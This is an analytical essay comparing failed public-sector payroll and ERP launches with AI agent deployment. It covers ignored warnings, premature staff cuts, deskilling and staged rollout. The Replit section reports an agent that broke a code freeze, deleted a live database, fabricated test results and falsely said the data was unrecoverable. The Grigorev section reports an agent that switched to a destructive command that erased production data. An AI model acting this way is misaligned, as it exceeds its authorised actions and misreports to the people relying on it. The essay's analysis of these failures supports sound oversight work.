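Keil estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of IT projects show escalation, half of them for a year or more. He gives no sample, so the estimate is only a rough guide. He points out that managers can become committed to a launch date as well as to a project. They may then agree that the system has serious faults and still see postponement as the failure to avoid.

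### How Phoenix's warnings stopped below the Deputy Minister

The Auditor General of Canada traced several warnings through the Phoenix project. An early one concerned the new pay office in Miramichi. The three executives running Phoenix expected each adviser to handle 200 employees' files under the old system and 400 under Phoenix. By July 2015, the department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, knew that advisers could manage only about 150, so the office could handle about 69,000 of the 92,000 files it already had. The executives kept their target, hired no more advisers and went ahead with transferring another 92,000 files, which would require each adviser to handle about 2.7 times as many files as before.

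Officials asked the other departments to complete readiness checklists, then turned the answers into dashboards. In February 2016, the dashboards showed the departments as ready. Officials later could not explain how they had calculated some of the measures or what data supported them, so the auditors read the original checklists. In January, departments had written that their personnel data did not match the data in Phoenix, and that hundreds of employees might be paid incorrectly or not at all. The department in charge had received these warnings, but the dashboards did not show them.

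Departments' concerns had already led the Treasury Board Secretariat to hire Gartner in December 2015. In its report of 11 February 2016, Gartner identified one critical risk, that Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time because testing was incomplete and defects might remain at launch. Gartner recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was simple and running the old system in parallel. The Secretariat passed the report to the department in charge before the launch. The Phoenix executives had been invited to take part in Gartner's assessment but did so only from late January. They launched Phoenix 13 days after the date of the report, without considering its recommendations.

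Fourteen departments, including some of the largest, also raised concerns shortly before a briefing on 29 January. The briefing was for more than 30 deputy and associate deputy ministers, the senior civil servants who run departments. Representatives of the department in charge acknowledged more than 100 outstanding defects but said staff could deal with them manually. They also warned that a delay would require more money and that there were too few advisers to keep the old system going. The meeting was only advisory, and the deputy ministers could not formally challenge the plan even though they were responsible for paying their own staff.

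A firm called S.i. Systems completed an external readiness review of Phoenix on 27 January. But the Phoenix executives had authority over the reviewers, helped write the interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers reported significant concerns about contingency plans, security and future upgrades, yet concluded that Phoenix was ready to launch on schedule.

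The Deputy Minister of Public Services and Procurement therefore heard about the project only from the three executives. The executives or people who reported to them chaired ten of Phoenix's 11 committees. The executives also took part in the eleventh, an external advisory committee, and passed its advice to the Deputy Minister themselves. The department's internal auditors could have reported to him directly. They had intended to audit Phoenix four times but never did.

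On 18 February, six days before the launch, the executives told the Deputy Minister that everything was ready. They did not mention the significant problems they knew about or the risks in Gartner's report. Nobody documented the decision to launch.

The executives may not have set out to deceive the Deputy Minister. The auditors, who had analysed the emails of ten senior officials, questioned whether the executives fully understood how serious the problems were. If they didn't, the deaf effect helped to cause the mum effect, since people who have dismissed a warning see little reason to pass it on. The Deputy Minister also bore some responsibility, because his position required him to ensure proper oversight. The Auditor General concluded only that full information could have led to a different decision, so the Deputy Minister might have gone ahead anyway.

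### Why Birmingham's suppliers accepted the launch

Birmingham's auditors found a culture in which bad news was unwelcome or officials felt uncomfortable giving it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council*. Progress reports put risks in the detail rather than the key messages, alongside overly optimistic plans for dealing with them. Councillors told the auditors that they felt unable to scrutinise the programme properly and relied on senior officials and suppliers.

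Officials knew about the system's problems throughout 2022 and up to March 2023, by which time the council had depended on it for the 11 months since its launch. But the auditors could not find a report to the cabinet or any other committee that clearly described those problems.

Mark Stocks of Grant Thornton told councillors in March 2025 that "nobody took ownership" of the programme. He said the information needed to stop the launch existed, but all the suppliers had advised going live. Computer Weekly's *Why did IT suppliers allow Birmingham City Council to go live* (2025) reports that the suppliers attached caveats to this advice, and that the council should have examined them. Officials had written that they were struggling with the bank reconciliation system and could not test some aspects of the main ledger.

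The auditors thought that senior officials and suppliers' staff had conflicting priorities, according to Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live*. The officials and staff were responsible for a safe launch, but they also wanted to keep to the budget, avoid more delay and protect their reputations. This explanation is plausible, but the suppliers' account is largely missing. The council commissioned a separate report on the suppliers' performance, but its findings are legally privileged, as Computer Weekly noted. One supplier, Ameo, provided both programme management and assurance, so it may have had to assess work it had helped to manage.

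A qualified approval also suits a supplier, because it avoids a quarrel with the customer and gives the supplier caveats to point to if the launch fails. The customer's committee may count it as a yes. Even honest approvals can mislead when each firm judges only its own part. If five suppliers are each 90 per cent sure that their part will work, and the risks are independent, the chance that all five parts work is 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Somebody therefore has to assess the whole system. According to The Stack, Birmingham relied on its suppliers' methods and lacked the capacity to check them.

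### What companies know about their own use of AI

Some executives now formally expect employees to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling all employees that he expected them to use it. Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews, and teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work. A reasonable argument for this policy is that people who never try a tool can't learn where it is useful. The memo is not evidence that anyone at Shopify hid a failure.

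The link between such mandates and bad reporting is an inference from the IT studies. An employee who reports an agent's mistakes may seem to be resisting the policy. A manager who has promised savings has a similar problem, as do the many CIOs who told Dataiku that their roles depended on showing gains from AI.

Counting how often people use AI could make this worse. Suppose the online shop ranks its clerks by the share of the agent's refund proposals they accept. A clerk who rejects a doubtful proposal lowers her own score, so she may start to let some through. If managers then see that clerks accept 98 per cent of proposals, they can't tell from that figure whether the agent is right that often or the clerks have stopped checking.

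The shop could find out by adding some deliberately wrong proposals and cancelling any that the clerks approve. If the clerks catch 6 out of 20, they catch about 30 per cent of errors. Their 2 per cent rejection rate then suggests about 6.7 per cent of the agent's proposals are wrong (0.02/0.3), assuming the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and the clerks reject only wrong proposals. With just 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 12 to 54 per cent, so the shop should plant more before relying on the result.

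Executives seem to be poorly informed about how their staff use AI. McClure and Gerdau report that senior leaders thought 4 per cent of employees used generative AI extensively, while the actual share was about three times higher. Many employees were using tools that their companies had not approved, which would give them a reason to keep quiet. These figures show that executives underestimated use, but do not show whether they overestimate the results, which would be the closer parallel to Phoenix.

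McClure and Gerdau also found no clear owner for AI oversight. Primary responsibility lay with information security in 21 per cent of cases, data and analytics in 17 per cent and a dedicated AI governance role in 14 per cent. A refund clerk who notices a pattern of bad decisions may not know whom to tell, and the person she tells may think it is another team's problem. Again, this is an inference, but it closely resembles what Stocks described in Birmingham.

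### Whether independent reviewers help

The obvious remedy is a reviewer who is independent of the project and reports to someone above it. Phoenix shows why both conditions matter. S.i. Systems worked under the executives it was reviewing, and Gartner's independent findings did not reach the Deputy Minister before the launch. The Auditor General recommended mandatory independent reviews, with conclusions sent to the responsible deputy minister, and the Secretariat agreed.

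In the US state that Keil and colleagues studied, project managers revealed as little as possible to the oversight board, even though it had independence and authority. The managers found the board's questions unfair and often humiliating, since it asked many of them in public. The reviewers took their reticence as a sign of incompetence or deceit and asked more questions, which made the managers more defensive. Keil and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing cycle of distrust, but acknowledge that it may work differently in private companies or where reviewers question managers in confidence.

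The same study describes some successes. Managers of one project had let the state spend half the budget for outside suppliers on a tenth of the promised functions, and had not explained the delays. They changed their reporting after the reviewers threatened an external audit at the agency's expense. On a second project, a formal warning led the agency to appoint a new project manager. The only project without misreporting was one whose staff had met with the reviewers and agreed on what to report. But on another project, the warning letters went to an agency executive who never told the project team about them.

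Keil warns that putting a more senior executive in charge may also backfire by increasing misreporting, perhaps because staff are more afraid of disappointing somebody powerful.

A reviewer therefore has to be close enough to the project for people to speak openly, but not so close that its managers can influence the findings. Experiments suggest that executives listen more to a partner than to an opponent, but the S.i. Systems case shows the danger of letting the project control a partner's review. One option is for the reviewer to cooperate with the project's staff while someone above the project appoints and pays the reviewer and receives the findings unedited.

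Managers can ignore even a well-placed reviewer. Sarens and Nuijten collected 11 cases in which managers disregarded an internal auditor's warning about an IT project. The researchers asked auditors for such cases, so the number does not show how often this happens. None of these studies compares the failure rates of similar projects with and without an independent reviewer. The argument for having one is that a reviewer could have prevented several of the ways Phoenix's warnings were lost.

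Keil recommends publicly stating in advance what counts as success and when funding will stop, which makes a warning harder to reinterpret later. For the refund agent, the shop's finance director could ask someone outside the team that runs it to check 200 randomly chosen refunds each month and send her the results directly. She could also decide before the launch that the agent will stop issuing refunds if more than 3 per cent of those checked are wrong. A project manager could still argue that a bad month was unusual, but the agent would already have stopped, and the manager would have to persuade her to restart it.

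## Experienced staff who leave before the new system works

In February 2016, Gartner recommended that Canada run its old pay system alongside Phoenix, but officials were already warning that too few pay advisers remained to keep the old one running. The government had told more than 700 advisers 16 months earlier that it was cutting their positions, because the business case counted their salaries as savings from the first year. Companies that adopt AI agents may also cut staff before they know how much work the agent will take over. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew such cuts in August 2025, and Klarna, a Swedish payments company, resumed hiring people for customer service.

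### Why the job cuts come first

A business case has to show savings by a certain year, and in office work most of the savings come from salaries. Finance officials then take the money out of that year's budget. Managers have to start the cuts months in advance because of notice periods and union agreements. If the software is late, or launches without some of its functions, the staff leave anyway. Those who can easily find other work may go well before their scheduled last day.

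Experienced staff who leave take their institutional knowledge with them, such as which hospital always reports its night shifts a week late. New software usually handles the ordinary cases first and leaves the exceptions to people, so this knowledge becomes more valuable just as the staff who have it are leaving.

In 2017 the Canadian government hired the consulting firm Goss Gilroy to study what had gone wrong before Phoenix's launch. The firm's report, *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, gives the planned savings as C$78.1 million a year, slightly more than the Auditor General's figure of about C$70 million. Only C$10.8 million of the C$78.1 million came from moving advisers into one office. The other 86 per cent depended on linking pay to the personnel systems, having employees and managers enter their own data, and automating calculations. These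 changes required working software and people who knew how to use it, yet the government expected the full savings in the first year.

The advisers received their notices in October 2014, and the cuts took effect on 1 April 2016. The second, larger group of departments moved to Phoenix three weeks later. Many advisers had already found other jobs, and their unfinished work became a backlog at the new pay office in Miramichi.

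The notices also made it harder to postpone the launch. Goss Gilroy found that cancelling or delaying the notices would have broken terms agreed with the unions, unless the most senior officials made an exception. The study relied mainly on interviews and workshops, and people who took part in a failed project have reason to say that they had no choice. But the dates fit this explanation, because the government had timed the job cuts to match the launch.

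### What the loss of experience did to Canada's pay office

Before the government centralised pay, each adviser handled 184 employees' files on average. The plan under Phoenix was to raise this to 400. At that rate, 460 advisers could serve exactly the 184,000 employees in the 46 departments the office was to cover, which left no slack for illness, training or a bad month.

Advisers actually handled about 150 files each, which the Auditor General of Canada attributed largely to a lack of training and experience, since many of the departments' advisers had not moved to Miramichi. The timing supports this explanation, because output per adviser fell by 18 per cent while the office was still using the old software, so Phoenix cannot have caused the fall. Distance from the departments they served may also have slowed the advisers down.

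If each adviser had handled 150 files, the office would have needed about 1,230 advisers for all 184,000 employees, roughly the number of positions the government was eliminating. Instead, the executives doubled the load on the existing 460 advisers. The 55 departments outside the scheme kept about 800 advisers for some 106,000 employees, or about 130 employees per adviser. The plan gave each Miramichi adviser three times as many employees as that.

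Pay advisers' knowledge was unusually hard to replace. The government had more than 80 collective agreements containing over 80,000 rules, and a newcomer could take several years to master the work. More than half of all pay changes reached the system at least 60 days late, and Phoenix handled late changes badly, so advisers often had to correct pay by hand. According to Goss Gilroy, some of the project's executives dismissed concerns by saying they were only "replacing a giant calculator". The government cut the advisers' positions without a formal process for passing on their knowledge, and the complete user manual was not ready until after the launch.

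Some of these advisers would have left anyway, because turnover among them was above average even before the project began. That turnover was one of the government's reasons for reorganising pay, and it was also a reason to record what the advisers knew before giving them notice.

The Government of Canada's *Current operations* reports that more than 1,800 people were processing pay at the office by March 2025. The plan had called for 550 positions. Much of their work was clearing a backlog, so a system that worked properly would have needed fewer people. The government's 2026 summary, *Lessons learned and applied to HR and pay transformation*, lists cutting capacity too early as one of four main weaknesses of the original project.

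### Birmingham's loss of expertise

Birmingham lost expertise through turnover rather than planned job cuts. The council's auditor, Grant Thornton, found that high turnover in senior and operational roles had worsened weaknesses in how the council ran its Oracle programme, Local Government Lawyer reported. The council also had too few skilled staff of its own, according to *Birmingham City Council's IT chaos as costs soar to £109m*. This shortage helps explain why its officials were unable to question the suppliers' advice to go live.

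Losing experienced staff remained a problem during the repair. Computer Weekly reports that Mark Stocks of Grant Thornton told councillors the council had lost corporate knowledge of the second installation when its finance officer, Fiona Greenway, left. An organisation can therefore lose essential knowledge without cutting any jobs if too few people hold it.

### How quickly organisations forget

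*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, examines how fast organisations lose what they have learned, using production records from the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. It estimates how much a yard's past experience improved its current output, allowing older experience to count for less. The results implied that only about 3 per cent of the knowledge a yard had at the start of a year would remain at the end.

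That estimate probably greatly overstated the rate of loss. Peter Thompson reanalysed the programme with data from the US National Archives in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and put the loss at between 3.6 and 5.7 per cent a month. At those rates, a yard would keep only 49 to 64 per cent of its knowledge after a year. Both studies infer knowledge from output, so they can't easily separate the effect of people leaving from that of other changes in the yards.

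Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman studied departures in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), using four years of records from the shops of a large American retail chain. On average, shops with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service, but turnover did no measurable harm in shops whose managers followed the chain's standard procedures closely. Those managers may have been better at their jobs in other ways, but the result suggests that an organisation can protect itself by writing down how it does its work and following those procedures, though this is probably easier in a shop than in a pay office with 80,000 rules.

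### Why an agent that resolves 60 per cent of cases may save only 20 per cent of the work

Suppose the online shop gets 10,000 refund requests a month and a clerk needs an average of six minutes for each, or 1,000 hours in total. The shop introduces an agent that resolves 60 per cent of the requests. A manager who counts requests will expect the clerks' work to fall to 400 hours.

But the agent mostly resolves the simple ones. If the 4,000 requests it passes on take twice the average time, or 12 minutes each, the clerks still have 800 hours of work. When an agent resolves a share *s* of the cases and the rest take *k* times the average time, the remaining human work, as a share of the original, is:

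(1 − s) × k = 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

The 6,000 requests the agent took over had needed only two minutes each. If the shop dismisses 60 per cent of its clerks, the rest can handle only 2,000 of the 4,000 difficult requests, and the backlog will grow by 2,000 every month. The shop could hire replacements, but they might be slower. If they were slower by the same proportion as Miramichi's advisers, who handled 150 files instead of 184, the difficult requests would take about 980 hours instead of 800, and almost all of the 200 hours saved would be lost.

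These numbers are invented, but a company can measure *k* in a pilot, before it cuts any jobs, by timing its clerks on the cases the agent passes to them. It should also consider that it may have to withdraw the agent, as most of the companies with live customer-service agents in Sinch's survey had done at least once. The shop would then need clerks for all 1,000 hours.

### The Commonwealth Bank's withdrawn job cuts

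In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank told its employees' union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because a new AI voice bot was answering customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, as Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports.

Staff disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, after what it described as repeated refusals to be open about call volumes. This account comes from the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, so it is one-sided.

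In August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts and apologised. It told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The affected staff could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. The Finance Sector Union's account is more specific. It says managers admitted they had not properly considered that a rise in calls would last for several months.

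Both sides could be right about the calls, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total rises by more than that. But even the bank's figure seems too small to justify the cuts. If each call takes ten minutes, including the paperwork, 2,000 calls are about 333 hours of work, or enough for roughly nine people on a 38-hour week. To occupy 45 people, each call would have to take about 51 minutes. The bank may have expected the bot to improve or had other reasons for the cuts, but it did not give its reasons publicly when it reversed the cuts.

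In this case, a bank announced job cuts based on an assessment that it soon admitted was wrong. The case does not show that the voice bot worked badly, and it is unclear whether the bot could do enough to count as an agent. The mistake was also easy to correct because the 45 workers had not yet left. Some of them had worked for the bank for decades, according to the union.

### Klarna's return to hiring

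Klarna went further than the Commonwealth Bank before changing course. In February 2024 the company said that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats, two-thirds of the total, in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. By that December Klarna's headcount had fallen by 22 per cent to 3,500. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said this was mostly because Klarna didn't replace people who left (Fortune, 2024).

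In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, and that the result was "lower quality". Fortune (2025) reported that the company was recruiting people again.

Some later accounts overstate this reversal. Information Age wrote that Klarna had rehired some of its human customer service staff after replacing them with chatbots. But Klarna told CX Dive, a customer service trade publication, that it was piloting a new kind of remote, flexible job aimed at students, professionals and entrepreneurs. One purpose was to replace some of the thousands of workers Klarna employed through outside firms. The chatbot still handled two-thirds of all inquiries, and Klarna said repeat problems had fallen by 25 per cent since the chatbot's launch.

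CX Dive writes that Klarna laid off workers, while Siemiatkowski attributed the fall in headcount mostly to attrition. An experienced employee takes the same knowledge away whether they resign or are dismissed, and hiring a student a year later doesn't bring it back. But it is an inference that lost experience caused the decline in quality. Klarna did not say that it had, or publish a measure of the decline, and customers may simply have disliked talking to a chatbot.

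No one knows how often companies reverse such cuts. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, reports that reversals are common enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang", but that companies do not always announce them. Hiring managers in several industries told Robert Half, a staffing firm, that they had cut jobs because of AI and later filled the same or similar ones. The statement includes no rate, and Robert Half makes money when companies hire.

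### Ford's veteran engineers

The best documented case of 2026 is the American carmaker Ford, although its tools were automated quality checks and not clearly agents. In June its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said that Ford had relied more and more on such systems without getting the results it wanted. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers* reports that Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product by giving AI its design requirements. In Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*, Poon said that Ford had not preserved what its experienced engineers knew before many of them left.

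Ford says it brought in 350 veteran engineers over three years. Some were former employees, but others came from suppliers, and Bussewitz reports that the company "hired or promoted" them, so fewer than 350 had left and returned. The veterans lead compulsory design reviews, train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools.

Ford then rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new cars' quality in their first three months, run by the market research company JD Power. Ford's executives gave the veterans much of the credit, but the survey can't separate the effect of their work from that of Ford's other changes. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that the company also credits AI, including a vision system with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants. Ford was still expecting more than US$1 billion in warranty and material costs this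 year.

The case suggests that Ford's written design requirements left out much of what its engineers knew, so an AI tool given only those requirements lacked that knowledge too. But none of these accounts shows that Ford dismissed engineers because it expected AI to do their jobs.

### How supervisors lose the skill to catch errors

A company can keep its experienced staff and still lose some of their skill. Suppose the shop's clerks now approve refunds the agent proposes instead of deciding on refunds themselves. They no longer practise making these decisions, and because most of the proposals are right, they have less reason to examine each one. When the agent makes an unusual mistake, the clerks may be less able to recognise it than they were before the shop started using the agent.

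The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it now applies to AI agents, and that supervising an agent weakens the abilities people need to supervise it. Their position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment.

Some of the evidence they cite is about attention. Experienced programmers who oversaw coding agents tended to trust an agent's plan to show what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who keep approving an agent's requests also stop looking closely at them. These are good reasons to worry about human approval as a safeguard. But a clerk who has stopped paying attention could start again the next day, and relearning a lost skill would take longer.

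Taking a tool away can show whether its users have lost skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and counted only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the centres introduced the tool, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

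That is a large decline, but the study was not a randomised trial, and other changes at the centres could have contributed. The AI tool highlighted suspicious areas on a screen, which is a much narrower task than an agent's. It is reasonable to infer that people who supervise agents lose skill in the same way, but the study did not test this.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They also consider the suggestion that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They accept that better tools would be part of a solution, but they argue that people rarely study explanations in detail, and that doing so takes the same skills that are declining.

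They also recommend that supervisors regularly do some of the work without the agent, and sometimes record their own decision before seeing its proposal. If the shop's clerks decided 300 of the agent's 6,000 simple requests themselves, at two minutes each, it would take only ten hours a month. The shop could see from these decisions whether the clerks were still good at the work. Planted errors, by contrast, test skill and attention together, so a missed one doesn't show which has declined.

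Training new clerks is a harder problem. They normally learn on simple cases, such as a cracked kettle, before handling customers with two accounts and a partial refund. If the agent takes all the simple cases, the shop has to train clerks some other way, or it will eventually have none who can check the agent's work.

### Whether agents can preserve what experienced staff know

The opposing view is that agents could reduce this kind of loss. An experienced clerk's knowledge is lost when she retires, but an agent that has learned from her decisions could keep it available to everyone for years. If so, organisations with high turnover, like Canada's pay offices, would gain the most.

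The best evidence for this view comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant was trained on past conversations and suggested replies, which workers could use or ignore. Workers with access to it resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced workers gained more, while the most experienced gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. One would expect this if the assistant was passing on the better workers' methods.

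The researchers also found that when the assistant stopped working, workers who had used it remained more productive than before they got it, so they seem to have learned from it. This counts against the idea that using AI always erodes skill, and it strengthens the objection that people will adapt. But these workers still handled every customer themselves, which gave them practice that a clerk who only approves an agent's refunds doesn't get.

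Canada is now trying something similar with its own pay backlog. The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named 'Ava'* reports that compensation advisers spent a year training an AI virtual agent called Ava. Infonews.ca reported that in an early test, Ava processed more than 4,300 backlog transactions with the help of 30 advisers. The government then set a target of 160,000 cases between April 2025 and June 2026, out of about 450,000 outstanding. In April 2026 the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* still listed this work as 9 per cent complete, or about 14,400 cases, though the page may have been out of date.

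The backlog consists of cases that people and software had already failed to resolve, so slow progress doesn't prove that the idea is wrong. But Ava needed experienced advisers to train it and others to work beside it. In its *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), the Government of Canada says it aims to give Ava routine tasks so that advisers have time for complex ones. Ford says its tools also improved after experienced engineers reprogrammed them. In both cases, the experts had to be present so that their knowledge could be built into the software.

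Old records are a poor substitute for experienced clerks, because they often show what a clerk decided but not why. A note might say that a customer received a full refund after 45 days, but not that the courier had lost the first parcel. An agent that learns from such notes may copy the exception and miss the reason for it. The shop could test for this by giving the agent 200 of last year's hardest complaints and asking the clerks who resolved them to mark its answers and explain what it missed. It would have to do this before those clerks left, because afterwards it could check the answers only against the notes.

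## Where AI agents differ from ERP systems

A company can usually try an AI agent on one task and switch it off if it works badly, which Queensland Health and the Canadian government couldn't easily do with their payroll systems. A premature launch should therefore usually do less harm with an agent than with an ERP system. That advantage disappears if the agent deletes records or sends money before anyone notices a problem. Agents also make some mistakes that are harder to find in advance.

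### Starting with one task

The parts of an ERP system share data, so an organisation can't easily introduce it in small pieces. Canada split the Phoenix launch into only two stages, two months apart. The online shop, by contrast, could start its refund agent on 5 per cent of complaints about kettles.

Some companies do start this way. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 recorded conference talks by people who build agents. Many teams had expected quick progress after early successes, then found their first deployments were unstable. Teams increasingly began with simple tasks and gave the agent more freedom as results came in. Engineers who give conference talks are probably more careful than most, so the talks don't show how common this practice is.

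Large web companies have released ordinary software gradually for years. *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, describes how Amazon starts a change on one machine and takes most of a week to extend it everywhere. Vercel, which hosts websites, releases changes to 5, 10, 25 and then 50 per cent of users, with six hours at each stage.

A smaller company can't simply copy that timetable. With 10,000 refunds a month, 5 per cent is about 17 a day, or four in a six-hour stage. An agent that got 3 per cent of refunds wrong would have an almost 90 per cent chance of getting all four right. The company would need about 18 days at 5 per cent to process 300 refunds, and longer to discover the errors if customers take weeks to complain.

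Starting small reduces the number of people a premature launch can harm. It also weakens escalation of commitment, since a manager who has spent £5,000 on a trial can abandon it more easily than one who has spent £50 million. Heavy use is expensive, though. The median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth US$2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which would be US$600,000 over 250 working days.

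### Switching an agent off does not reverse what it did

Both governments had to keep their payroll systems running while they repaired them. The shop can stop its agent in minutes if someone has already built an off switch and the clerks can take over. This is probably the agent's greatest advantage over an ERP system, but stopping the agent only prevents further mistakes.

paddo lists changes that have no undo, including sent emails and transferred money. If the agent refunds 400 customers twice, the shop can ask for the money back, but it can't make the refunds not have happened. The shop could hold each refund for 24 hours before releasing it, which would turn many permanent mistakes into reversible ones at the price of a slower service.

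People may also become reluctant to switch agents off. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Such a team could still switch its agents off, but it would expect to lose a lot of output.

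### Replit's agent deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a software industry community, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from plain-language instructions. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted his company's live database, Tom's Hardware reports. The lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

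Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything. He had also told it to always show him proposed changes first, according to the AI Incident Database and SFist (2025). According to the database, the agent had also fabricated test results.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin tried it and recovered his data, according to Vanlightly, who writes about software systems. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data for good.

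Several news reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation of a mistake whether or not the explanation is true. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful explanation when he wrote that an agent working in development had been able to delete production data, which should never be possible. He promised to separate the development and production databases and improve the rollback.

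The freeze was an instruction that the agent could fail to follow. When an accountant closes a month in an ERP system, the software rejects new entries for that month. A company that limits its agent only through written instructions has a weaker safeguard, so a premature launch is more dangerous. The company can largely avoid this problem by not giving the agent permission to delete anything.

### Grigorev's agent had advised against the risky set-up

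Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes what happened over the next hour.

Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud equipment according to written files. Terraform records the equipment it manages in a state file. Claude Code advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps US$5 to US$10 a month.

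The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing equipment as missing and started rebuilding everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items, stopped the process, and told the agent to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to his new computer and pointed the agent to it.

Grigorev did not notice that the agent had then replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. When the agent could not finish deleting the duplicates one by one, it proposed using Terraform's destroy command, which it described as cleaner and simpler. This seemed logical to him, so he let the agent run the command. It deleted the platform, its database and the automatic backups, which held two and a half years of students' work.

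Grigorev could no longer see any backup. He paid for faster support, which added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill, and Amazon's staff found a copy he couldn't see. They restored it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev calls the loss his own fault, and the record mostly supports this. He rejected the safer setup, gave the agent power to delete live equipment and had never fully tested whether he could restore a backup. Canada made a similar mistake when it launched Phoenix with an untested contingency plan. Yet Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview published by Rootly, which sells software for handling such incidents.

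But the agent also contributed to the loss. A conventional clean-up program would probably have stopped with an error when it could not delete the duplicates. The agent switched to a more destructive method and gave a reason convincing enough for an expert to accept. Being able to change methods makes agents useful, but it also means that someone who approves a task may not have approved the method the agent ends up using.

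Both incidents involved programming agents and people working with few colleagues or controls, so they can't show how often large companies lose data this way. But people may have little time to intervene when an agent makes a mistake. Phoenix's executives had months of warnings before the launch, while Grigorev lost his platform about an hour after starting work.

### Mistakes that vary and look correct

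An ERP system with a wrong overtime rule makes the same mistake every time the rule applies, so one good test can find it. An agent may handle a complaint correctly on Monday and the same complaint wrongly on Tuesday. Its random mistakes affect fewer customers at once, but one successful test is much weaker evidence that it will handle the next case correctly.

Agents' mistakes can also be hard to recognise. An employee who receives no pay knows something is wrong, but a customer who receives a polite, well-written refusal may wrongly assume that the shop's policy excludes cracked kettles. Nobody would then report the error, and the shop might count the complaint as resolved.

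Software teams report something similar with AI-written code. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 engineering leaders in June 2026. According to paddo, 94 per cent rated AI-written code better than human-written code at review, but 78 per cent had seen more failures in live systems that they traced to AI-written code. The survey didn't follow individual changes from review to failure, so it can't show that reviewers approved the code that later failed.

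*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders by the debugging company Undo. The leaders said 35 per cent of AI-generated code went live before their teams fully understood it, and 81 per cent of them said they had experienced an AI-linked incident or outage in the previous six months. These figures are estimates from memory, and Undo sells products that help find faults.

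Specialists can miss errors as well. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Outsiders could check the mathematics because OpenAI had published it, but a company's refund decisions don't get that scrutiny.

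Inconsistent and plausible mistakes both make premature deployment more dangerous, because ordinary tests and customer complaints are less likely to reveal them.

### Agents that each obey their limits can break a shared one

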